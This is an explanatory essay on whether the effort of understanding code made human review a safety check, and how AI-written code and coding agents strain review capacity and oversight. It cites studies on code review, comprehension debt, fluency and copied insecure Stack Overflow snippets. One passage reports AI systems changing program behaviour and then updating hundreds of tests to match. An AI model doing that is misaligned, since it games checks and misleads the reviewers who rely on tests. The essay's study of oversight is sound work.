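# Review friction: whether the effort of understanding borrowed work kept it safe, and what replaces it when AI writes the work

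## The claim that effort was a safety check

Review friction is the time and mental effort a person must spend to understand work made by someone or something else before using or approving it. Editors put this effort into manuscripts, and software engineers put it into colleagues' code. Organisations have usually treated it as a burden. Now that AI writes much of the new code, some engineers argue that the effort also served as a safety check. People could not easily use or approve work they did not understand, and they caught mistakes while working to understand it, although nobody had designed the process for that purpose. If these engineers are right, AI weakens a safeguard that few people knew they had, because it produces long, polished work faster than anyone can read it.

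The question matters for human oversight of AI in general, because many plans for supervising AI systems end with a person approving what the system produced. Most of the evidence comes from software, where code review leaves records of who approved a change, how long they took and what they objected to.

"Review friction" is a label for the idea, not an established technical term. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) uses the phrase for visible signs of trouble during a review, such as comments that block a change, rounds of revision and time until acceptance. In that study, AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking comment threads as human-written ones. These measures miss some of the effort meant here, because a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment adds almost nothing to them.

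### How a change reaches the codebase

A codebase is all the source code behind a program. Programmers on a team rarely edit the shared version directly. They work on separate copies, called branches, and submit each result as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before anyone merges it (accepts it into the shared codebase).

Google has published a chapter on how it reviews code, and although practice varies between companies, the sequence is typical. The author uploads the change to a review tool, which shows a "diff", a comparison of the new code with the old. After reading through the diff, the author sends it to one or more reviewers. They post comments, the author revises and replies, and this can go several rounds. When a reviewer is satisfied, they mark the change "looks good to me", and the author may then add it to the codebase. At Google that mark certifies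 that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. The company values understandability more than catching errors, since many people will later have to read and maintain the code.

GitHub's *Pull request reviews* explains that reviewers on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, can comment on a change, approve it or request changes. Administrators can require a set number of approvals before a merge, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, they can also bypass that requirement by default. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* adds that people who assign a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI system, cannot approve the result either. Copilot can also act as an AI reviewer, which inspects a proposed change and comments on it or gives a verdict, but its approval does not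 count toward the required number. If a project requires approval and prevents bypassing, a second person has to click "approve", but no rule checks whether that person understood the change.

Automated tests run alongside the human review. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Many teams have a server run all the tests whenever someone submits a change, which is called continuous integration, along with "linters" that scan the text of the code for suspicious patterns. A project can block the merge until every required check passes. Tests are fast and apply the same checks every time, but they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to specify. In *Comprehension Debt*, the engineer and writer Addy Osmani (2026) gives the example of items that turn completely transparent when a user drags them across the screen.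 Nobody writes a test for this because nobody thinks of it. He also points to cases where an AI system changes how a program behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match. Passing those tests shows only that the code and the tests agree, not that either is right.

AI can enter this process as autocomplete or as an agent. Autocomplete works inside the editor while a person is writing. In the editor VS Code, a suggestion appears as dimmed text at the cursor, ranging from the rest of the line to a whole new block. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or Escape to dismiss it. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that people accept. The term also covers the share of whole changes, or of an agent's requests for permission, that a person approves.

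A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps and can submit its own pull request. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that works in the background on a temporary machine after a person assigns it a task. It explores the code, edits a branch, runs the tests and linters, opens a pull request, and writes the notes that accompany each change. GitHub says automating these steps saves effort that is hard to justify for routine work. A programmer using autocomplete still assembles the change piece by piece, whereas an agent's finished change can reach a reviewer without anyone having read it.

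### What the proponents argue

The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis puts the claim most sharply in his May 2026 essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. He argues that a programmer with a non-trivial task in unfamiliar code has to understand that code first, because otherwise the attempt will most likely fail. He calls this an "objective built-in control gate" of human-only software development. The word "objective" is important to the argument because programmers could learn from failure that they had not understood the code, without having to judge their own understanding.

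When a person reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed continuous integration, misunderstanding the code has no immediate consequence, because it has already passed its tests. Reviewers have to judge for themselves whether they understand it. Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people judge this badly. When asked how a sewing machine or a can opener works, they discover that they can explain far less than they believed. He expects fluent output and automation bias to make the problem worse. Fluent output reads smoothly and looks competent whether or not it is correct. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it missed, instead of checking independently. A reviewer might approve a routine that duplicates an existing one, or fail to notice that the code for handling an error is missing.

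Spinellis compares an author in the old process with a reviewer in the new one. The comparison is fair, because someone who prompts an agent has become the first reviewer of its work, regardless of whose name is on the pull request. But the old process never guaranteed understanding, because programmers could paste in code from elsewhere, see that it ran and move on.

Michaela Greiler has spent more than ten years helping companies improve their code reviews. In a draft essay, *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, she argues that review was practical for decades because a meaningful change usually took longer to produce than to read and evaluate. Agents have reversed this, and she distinguishes two failures that result.

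Surrender happens when reviewers still believe in review but lack the capacity to keep up, so changes wait, get a superficial look, or go in unread. It can happen even in a conscientious team, because a carefully prepared change still takes time to understand. Exploitation is a failure of responsibility in which the author has not seriously checked the change, or has left no sign of doing so, and the reviewer may be the first person to read it carefully. Sam Saffron (2025), in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, describes how this affects open-source maintainers, who look after shared projects. A contributor spends a few minutes on prompts, and an engineer then needs hours or even days to decipher the result. Surrender calls for more reviewing capacity or less code, but neither would cure exploitation, which can occur even when only one pull request is waiting.

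Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that code review worked because of "a happy accident of relative speed": experienced engineers read new code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it. As a side effect of reading one another's changes, the team learned how its system fitted together. When this stops, the team accumulates comprehension debt, the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. Engineers tend to notice technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that slow down later work, because everything gets harder to change. On Osmani's account, comprehension debt is harder to see. The code looks clean and the tests pass, so the gap goes unnoticed until somebody needs to explain why the system behaves as it does.

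He uses agents himself to sort incoming pull requests on his own projects, and says he ships more than he did a year ago. Other proponents don't want all the old slowness back either. In a July 2026 passage that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the programmer Armin Ronacher grants that much of it was waste, but says some of this friction "synchronizes people" by passing one person's understanding of a system to another.

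### Four parts that evidence can test

These arguments run together several mechanisms that could hold or fail separately. Taken apart, the claim says four things about work before AI:

1. Effort forced the author to understand the work.
2. Effort forced the reviewer to understand it.
3. Slow production limited how much work arrived for review.
4. Visible effort told the reviewer how far to trust the work.

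None of these requires AI-written code to be easier to read. Greiler thinks a human needs almost as long to review a change as before. But if the claim is right, people can now skip the effort and still have code that runs.

If writing code forced authors to understand it, those who hand the writing to an agent should understand their own changes less well. They should have trouble answering a reviewer's questions and submit more work that is plausible but wrong, which reads well and passes the obvious checks but fails a stricter test. Google's chapter adds that authors take a little extra care when they expect a review, for instance by finishing tests they would otherwise have put off. An agent can finish those tests without the author taking that care. The claim about authors would be weaker if programmers who copied code before AI made no more mistakes than those who wrote their own, or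 if people who work with agents could explain the results just as well.

The claim looks weaker for reviewers. Osmani writes that reading a colleague's pull request "forces comprehension", but a reviewer has always been able to press "approve" without reading. Reviewers could at least ask a human author what they intended, whereas AI-written code may come with no one to ask. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds this difficulty into a causal theory of review. The prediction is that reviewers will approve AI-written changes they cannot explain, and that their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong items they approve, will be higher than for human-written changes of similar difficulty.

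Reviewers' confidence is a poor test of their understanding. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. If Spinellis is right about how people judge their own understanding, some of that 26% are mistaken, and some of the others may understand more than they think.

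If slow production kept borrowed work safe, it did so mostly by limiting how much reviewers had to check. Once AI writes the code, changes should become larger and more frequent, queues should lengthen, and reviewers should spend less time on each line. Rubber-stamping, which is approving work without inspecting it enough to find a fault, should become more common. So should habituation, a decline in scrutiny as a reviewer sees more items of the same kind. These effects should depend on the reviewer's load, not on who wrote the code. A reviewer with three AI-written changes a week should do about as well as before, and one overloaded with human-written changes should do badly too.

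Some evidence suggests that the review load has grown. The AI company Anthropic said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that code output per engineer had risen 200% in a year and that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". In the survey that Kerner reports, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Anthropic was launching an AI reviewer at the time, and a company that sells one sponsored the survey, so both companies had an interest in the finding. An AI reviewer could relieve the bottleneck without restoring any person's understanding. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that would let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided.

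The last part concerns trust. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source projects at GitHub, writes that clean code and the handling of complexity used to mean that someone had spent time understanding the codebase. AI can now produce both in seconds. Polish is therefore likely to become a worse guide to correctness, and reviewers who still rely on it are likely to accept more faulty work. Careful authors can also lose credit they have earned, because, as Greiler points out, a reviewer often cannot tell at first whether the author steered and checked the agent carefully or pasted in a short prompt.

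If effort has stopped working as a signal, projects should be looking for others, and some have. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a system by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that lets a project accept contributions only from people an existing contributor has vouched for. It replaces reviewers' judgment of apparent effort with trust in the contributor.

### The rival view

Others hold that review was often shallow long before AI, and that the checks that mattered were testing and running the software. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain writes that every engineering organisation he has talked to had rubber-stamp approvals and reviewers skimming 500-line diffs, and that teams learned to rely on gradual releases and instant reversals instead. Jain heads a company that sells tools to engineering teams, but the veteran programmer Kent Beck makes much the same complaint about review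 before AI in *Party of one for code review*. Martin Monperrus goes furthest in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that coding agents have made human review unnecessary.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Willison, who tells programmers not to submit code they have not reviewed themselves, also holds that looking over every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. In October 2026, Osmani co-wrote an account of how Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews its work, and it treats whether a human read the code as an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong. Brian Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, thinks AI inherited and amplified bad reviewing habits, but he also warns that teams shared knowledge through review and that automatically finding defects would not replace this.

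The camps disagree about what happens when people read less. If tests and gradual releases kept borrowed work safe, the number of faults that reach users should hold steady as people read less, so long as those checks keep up. If the effort of understanding the work provided some of the safety, faults should rise even in teams with good tests.

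## Why effort might work as a check

When people read less, the amount of harm depends on how reading had been catching faults. Part of the explanation is practical rather than psychological, since finding a fault takes time and reviewers have limited time.

### A fixed amount of reviewing time

Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a week, 20% of incoming changes contain a fault, and the chance of catching a fault after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/20). These numbers are invented to illustrate how the quantities interact. Each further minute has about a 5% chance of exposing a fault that is still hidden, so review has diminishing returns. Spending 15 minutes on each change catches just over half of the faults, and spending 30 minutes catches 78%.

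When ten changes arrive, the reviewer can spend 30 minutes on each. On average, two of the ten are faulty, and the reviewer misses each of those with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%, so about 0.45 faults get through. When twenty changes arrive, an average of four are faulty, and at 15 minutes each the reviewer misses 47% of them, so about 1.9 get through. That is more than four times as many, because there are twice as many faults and the reviewer is slightly more than twice as likely to miss each one.

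The fault rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4.7% to bring the number back to 0.45. An AI system that halved the rate to 10% would still leave twice as many faults as before. If the rate stayed at 20%, the reviewer would need about 44 minutes per change, or 877 minutes in all, nearly three times the old time budget for twice the work.

Polish could make matters worse by hiding faults better. Replacing 20 with 30 in the formula makes each fault take half as long again to find, on average:

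| Changes per week | Minutes on each | Faults let through | Faults let through if polish slows detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 15 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

With slower detection and twenty changes, the fault rate would have to fall to about 3.7%. In this example, though, doubling the number of changes does more harm than making them more polished.

The result assumes that total reviewing time stays fixed and the fault rate does not fall. Under those assumptions, doubling the number of changes at least doubles the faults that get through, whatever the shape of the curve. How far the increase exceeds double depends on the curve and on how thorough the reviewing used to be. A reviewer who gave each change five minutes was already missing 78% of the faults. Cutting that to two and a half minutes raises the misses to 88%, so with twice as many changes,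 the number of faults let through rises only about 2.3 times. If review before AI was as shallow as Jain and Beck say, higher volume weakened it less.

The model leaves out automated tests, which lower the fault rate before review, but the faults they miss may take longer to find. In the model, the reviewer also divides the time evenly among the changes, which a sensible reviewer would not do. If all four faults were in ten changes the reviewer could identify in advance, spending 30 minutes on each of those and ignoring the rest would let through about 0.9 faults instead of 1.9.

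Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models researchers who face a large number of papers and do choose where to look. They know each author's reputation, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. They can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Suppose using a correct paper is worth 1, using a wrong one does damage of 2, and the effort of checking subtracts 0.3. Checking is then the best choice for authors who are right between 30% and 85% of the time. Readers ignore authors below that range and trust those above it. As papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention, so the effort of each check subtracts more. If it subtracts 0.6, the range shrinks to between 60% and 70%.

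In the model, if writing took no effort, readers would check almost none of the papers and would choose which ones to use by reputation alone. This shift toward reputation reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Nobody has tested the model on real readers, but Kuhle cites an experiment that fits part of it. In that experiment, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65% when it listed only a junior co-author. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) predicts something similar for institutions with too much to supervise. Their reviewers keep approving at the usual pace, but in batches or by the applicant's affiliation and reputation, so nothing seems to have changed from outside.

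Length has a similar effect within a single piece of work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a checker who examines a few randomly chosen claims in a document and passes the whole document if those are sound. If 2 of 40 claims are false, a check of 5 claims misses both about 76% of the time. For long documents, the chance of missing every error is roughly e^(−bf/n), where b is the number of claims checked, f the number of false ones and n the total. The review-time model has the same exponential form.

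Padding a document with true claims therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes passing weaker evidence that it is sound. Bańka and Chudziak started with a pool in which half the documents were sound and each of the others contained two false claims. With 10 claims per document and 5 checks, 82% of the documents that passed were sound. With 80 claims and still 5 checks, 94% of all documents passed, and only 53% of those were sound, barely above the 50% expected with no check. Keeping the sound share of passing documents at 80% took 5 checks for 10 claims but 40 checks for 80. Bańka and Chudziak used claims with known labels and a checker that never made mistakes, so their experiments confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about human reviewers, who look first where they expect trouble.

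### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

Reviewers may also check polished work less closely than they have time to, because it feels right. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency". Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students judged a statement true more often when it appeared in a highly visible colour, such as blue, than in a fainter one, such as yellow. The usual explanation, set out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), is that people learn from experience that information they take in easily tends to be true, so they come to use ease as a cue for truth.

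The colour effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and it may not be reliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (2025) reports two online studies in which participants read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them.

People can also unlearn the cue. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, changed the relationship between ease and truth during a learning phase, and afterwards the usual effect reversed. Reviewers could presumably learn to distrust polish in the same way. But they would have to find out which of the polished changes they approved were wrong, and in software that can take months, or somebody else may find out instead.

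Adam Alter and colleagues argued in 2007 that difficulty might make people more careful. They gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people would say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 of the three on average, while those who read them in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45. If the result had held up, it would have supported a very broad case for friction, that almost any obstacle makes people think harder.

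The finding that a hard-to-read font helps people solve problems did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. People averaged 1.43 correct answers with the clear font and 1.42 with the hard one. The original difference came from a single problem, which only 4 of the 20 students in the clear-font group had solved. Half of a larger sample of Princeton students solved that problem, so the clear-font group had probably done unusually badly. Where timings were available, the hard font slowed people from about 50 seconds to 53 without making them more accurate.

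A related experiment by Alter's team, on logic puzzles, also failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated it with 2,580 people in English-language laboratories, who solved about the same number of puzzles in either font. People still promote the idea, and Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, found a business magazine advising designers of AI transcription tools to use harder-to-read fonts so that people would catch more errors.

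These failures are evidence against the view that any difficulty makes people think, but not against the narrower claim that people come to understand something by doing the work that understanding requires, such as tracing what a program does when its input is empty. Squinting at a faint font isn't that kind of work. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, Thompson and colleagues (2013) distinguish how easily a person can read a problem from how easily an answer comes to mind, and argue that the two affect thinking differently.

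With AI-written code, the reviewer's quick answer is probably the greater danger. Familiar style and passing tests may lead a reviewer to think the code is fine before they have traced any of it. The faults may also be harder to see, according to Spinellis. A reviewer can often catch a colleague's mistake because the two think differently, but a language model builds code from likely continuations, so its faults tend to look like correct code.

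### Overestimating one's own understanding

Reviewers who feel that they understand a change have little reason to keep studying it. The sewing-machine research that Spinellis cites, by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), gives reason to doubt that feeling. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. The initial overestimate, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

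This finding has held up better than the one about fonts. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reproduced it in three preregistered experiments. Two of these included a group that explained nothing, in case people simply give lower ratings the second time. Trying to explain a zip also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Failing at one explanation seems to make people doubt their knowledge more widely.

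Writing code by hand resembles the explaining stage of these experiments, because the author has to supply every step and notices when one is missing. Reading a finished change is closer to giving the first rating. A summary of the change may strengthen the illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works, and an agent's notes can tell a reviewer in one sentence what the code does. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that such illusions will grow as people come to count whatever they can ask an AI as something they know.

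These experiments did not directly test the claim about review. The ratings measured how well people thought they understood household objects and natural phenomena, not whether they could find faults. Having to explain a change might make reviewers less confident that they understand it without helping them find the bug, unless they respond by rereading the code.

### Effort as a signal of care

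In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how people can use visible effort to judge whom to trust. A receiver can learn from a signal when sending it is enough easier for a good sender than a bad one that only good senders find it worthwhile. A programmer who knows a project well can describe a change accurately in a few minutes. Someone who doesn't would have to study the project first, and might not bother. A reviewer could therefore learn something from a good description without knowing how long it took to write. If an agent will write a good description for either person, the reviewer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

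The best measurements come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid with a price and a short written proposal. Before AI writing tools spread, employers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in how well a proposal was tailored to the job about as much as a $26 lower price, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because it reflected the time a worker had spent on the application, and that predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more effort tended to be less well tailored.

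*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers responded after the site launched that tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private contact from an employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters had used it, so careful writers got less credit for their care. Employers turned to applicants' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. That could favour established workers over newcomers, much as in Kuhle's model.

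How much this hurt the market is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market with no written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation was a poor substitute, because everything else employers could see about a worker explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the launch. The evidence that writing stops being a useful signal when it takes little effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that losing the signal does much harm.

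Reviewers of pull requests seem to be looking for replacements too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 82.4% of survey respondents gave great weight to a contributor's professional response to initial feedback, and 81.2% to evidence of testing. Only 23.4% gave the same weight to an active GitHub profile, so by their own account these reviewers have not turned to reputation as the employers did. It is hard to answer questions well without understanding the change. But agents can also draft replies, and if contributors pass these on unread, the replies will become as uninformative as the descriptions.

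### What practitioners think is happening

Shyam Agarwal, Courtney Miller, Christian Kästner and Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University combined many of these mechanisms into a causal theory in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They gathered 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered out those not about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled passages in the sample from neutral, critical and favourable viewpoints, so that both sides of the dispute would be represented. It produced 4,838 labels, each with a verbatim quotation. The researchers also had a model extract causal statements directly, but the 15,029 results were shallow and overlapping, so they built the theory largely by hand. The theory links 26 concepts through 67 relationships.

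Most of the paths run through reviewer skill and review depth, which is the attention a reviewer gives a change. A high volume of changes reduces depth because reviewers start to skim, and a sustained load also reduces their motivation. Work that looks plausible reduces depth because, as one practitioner put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". The reviewer then approves faster, which can look like efficiency.

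Lost intent affects review less directly. With no author to ask, a reviewer has to work out what the code is for before judging whether it does that. Practitioners describe this as slow and dispiriting, and according to the theory, a less motivated reviewer looks less closely. Even a fully attentive reviewer may miss more faults without knowing clearly what the code was meant to do.

Scepticism has the opposite effect, because reviewers who expect AI-written code to be wrong read it more slowly and catch more errors. Polished output makes reviewers less sceptical, but seeing a system give different output from one run to the next makes them more so. Unkelbach's experiments make this plausible, since his participants also changed how they interpreted a cue after learning from experience that it was misleading.

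The theory also contains a feedback loop. People become better reviewers by reviewing closely and by writing code, so those who skim large numbers of AI-written changes get less practice at both. They also build up comprehension debt, which makes the next change to the same codebase harder to judge. In the review-time model, the 20 would rise as reviewers lost skill, and more faults would get through even if the volume stopped growing. The loop can also work in reverse, as sceptical reviewers read deeply and improve. But attention alone may not be enough, because reviewers who concentrate on a change's purpose and architecture and leave the individual lines to an AI reviewer can build up comprehension debt even while working hard.

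These findings describe what practitioners believe, but the study does not test whether they are right. It calls its theory "proposed" and acknowledges that practitioners' writing over-represents vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell. AI may have written some of the documents. Thousands of posts can also agree because their writers read one another. The study's pull request data cannot settle the question, since some trends reverse under different but equally defensible analyses.

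The map is still useful for deciding what to measure, because the causes call for different remedies. Giving reviewers less to review should help a team whose reviewers are short of time. It would help less if reviewers have time but trust work because it looks polished, and it would not help them find the intention behind the work if nobody had one.

### Friction also slows good work

Reviewers spend effort on sound changes as well as faulty ones. In the review-time model, eight of every ten changes are sound, so the reviewer spends 240 of the 300 minutes on work with no fault to find. Some of that time may teach the reviewer about the codebase, but it also delays good changes and leaves the reviewer more tired for the next one. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* report this fatigue, and the theory includes it, with more time spent reviewing lowering motivation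 and, in turn, depth. Requiring more review could therefore make reviews less thorough. The theory also predicts that requiring human approval for every change will lengthen waits, while requiring it only for risky changes can shorten them.

The problem is worse for open-source projects. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) finds that communities overwhelmed by poor AI-generated contributions prefer defences that take them little effort, and warns that these can lead projects to stop accepting work from strangers. That would exclude good contributors as well as careless ones.

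A signal that takes effort to produce can work as a safeguard and still have little net benefit, because producing it uses up the sender's time. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the loss of written signals reduced the combined gains of workers and employers by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing proposals.

Some proponents accept this and defend only certain kinds of friction. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes friction that makes a person weigh competing arguments, for example by showing them AI systems that disagree, from clutter and delay, which only waste attention. The paper argues for this distinction but doesn't test it. The font experiments give some reason to take it seriously, because people in them slowed down but reasoned no better.

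Spence's theory suggests that an obstacle is worth keeping if it is harder for careless contributors than for careful ones. A compulsory waiting period delays both equally, so it doesn't separate them. A request to explain the change does, because explaining it is much harder for someone who never understood it, as long as that person can't have an agent answer instead.

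## Copied code and code review before AI

Long before AI could write code, programmers copied code from websites and approved other people's code in review. If the effort of understanding that code kept it safe, studies from before AI should show that programmers understood what they copied and caught serious faults in what they reviewed.

### Code copied from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers post questions and answers, often with short pieces of code called snippets. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues measured how much of its insecure code had reached Android apps. They collected the site's Android posts up to March 2016 and kept 3,834 distinct snippets that called security libraries, such as those for encryption. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 of these by hand as secure or insecure, and the team trained a classifier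 on the labels to sort the full set. The classifier marked 1,161 snippets (30%) as insecure.

The team then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for code with the same structure, constants and method names, so renaming a variable would not hide a copy. They found security-related snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

One snippet accounted for most of the matches, appearing in 180,388 apps. When an app connects to a server, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and code called a TrustManager determines whether the app accepts it. The snippet replaces the TrustManager with an empty version that accepts every certificate. An attacker on the network can then pose as the server and read what the app sends. The connection still works, so a programmer who runs the app sees nothing wrong.

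Spinellis argues that programmers who have not understood the code will most likely fail at the task. That holds only for mistakes that make a program fail visibly. Accepting every certificate makes the program appear to work, because it removes an error that would otherwise stop the connection.

The 15.4% figure probably overstates the copying. The method counts any app with an empty TrustManager as a match, although a programmer could write one without visiting Stack Overflow, or include a library that contains one. The other insecure snippets still appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4%. Matches were also far more common for code in questions (198,347 apps) than for code in answers (40,786), and people who ask for help often post code they already have. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove where the code came from, but snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

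Warnings did not stop developers from copying insecure snippets. Commenters had warned about the most common one, and in general insecure snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than those without. Popularity may explain the pattern, because insecure answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, compared with 10,001 for those without.

### An experiment on where programmers look for help

A laboratory experiment gives some idea of what the programmers understood, which app records cannot show. In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 people four Android programming tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Most were students, and 14 had worked as programmers. One group could use only Stack Overflow, one only Android's official documentation, one only two books, and the last could use anything. The instructions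 did not mention security, but every task had both secure and insecure solutions. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure one.

People restricted to Stack Overflow produced working code for 67% of tasks, compared with 66% for books and 40% for the official documentation. Among the working solutions, 18 of 35 were secure in the Stack Overflow group, 27 of 37 in the book group and 18 of 21 in the documentation group. Multiplying these shares gives the outcome for all the tasks each group attempted:

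| Source allowed | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Books | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Official documentation | 34% | 6% | 60% |

Stack Overflow and the official documentation led to about the same share of secure, working solutions. Of the remaining attempts, most of those using the documentation produced nothing that worked, while half of those using Stack Overflow produced code that worked but was insecure. The difficulty of the documentation acted somewhat like the gate Spinellis describes.

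The effort of understanding code was an unreliable safeguard, though. Some people using the documentation or books could explain the secure approach, and even sketch it in pseudocode, but could not turn it into working code. Several people in the Stack Overflow group had the reverse problem and scrolled through snippets they did not understand. Some understood the danger, including one participant who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway, though people may take more risks in a study than with a real product.

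Books did best overall, which suggests that a source can help people finish tasks without making their code as insecure as Stack Overflow did. But participants found books the hardest source to use, and only one person in the free-choice group opened one. That group usually read some official documentation first, then pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Nineteen of the group's 29 working solutions were secure. Professionals completed more tasks than the other participants, averaging 2.8 of the four compared with 2.1, but their working solutions were about as likely to be insecure.

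The sample was small and the deadlines were tight, but the team's original conference paper, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, reports that many of the participants' security errors also appeared in a random sample of 200,000 apps from Google Play.

Borrowing code therefore never forced people to understand it. Programmers sometimes had to understand code because they had no ready-made answer, but Stack Overflow had already made that less common before coding agents existed. They still had to find a snippet and fit it into their program, whereas an agent can deliver the whole change already fitted.

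### What reviewers looked for and what they found

Review gives a second person a chance to understand code that its author did not understand. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. They watched 17 developers and testers review real changes and interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 discussion threads by subject.

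Finding defects was the main reason 44% of the programmers gave for reviewing code, more than gave any other reason. Yet only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code more readable or deleting unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic errors, most of them simple, such as overlooking an unusual input. Six were about high-level problems and five were about security.

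Comment counts are a rough measure of what review achieves, because one comment that prevents a data leak can be worth more than fifty about variable names. The study also could not measure how many defects the reviewers missed. And because it sampled only threads with at least two comments, it excluded changes that a reviewer approved without comment, so these percentages don't show how common rubber-stamping was at Microsoft.

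The second most common kind of comment was about understanding: reviewers asked why the author had made a change, and the author explained. Interviewees called understanding the change the hardest part of reviewing and linked their complaints about lack of time to it. In the survey, programmers said finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Some 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper.

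Reviewers who wanted to understand a change read its description, ran the code and emailed the author. In 20% to 40% of cases they talked to the author in person. But reviewers could also take part without understanding much. Some admitted that in unfamiliar code they looked only for obvious bugs, and others complained that some colleagues commented on formatting and missed real mistakes.

This partly supports Osmani's view of what reading a colleague's code does. Reviewers often came to understand the code, and all but one interviewee gave learning or teaching as a reason for reviewing code. But the process let reviewers decide how thoroughly to understand it.

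### Review and defects after release

Defects in the finished software matter more to users than reviewers' comments do. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component, meaning a directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression to estimate how that count varied with review, controlling for other predictors of defects, such as the component's size, its past defects and how many people had worked on it.

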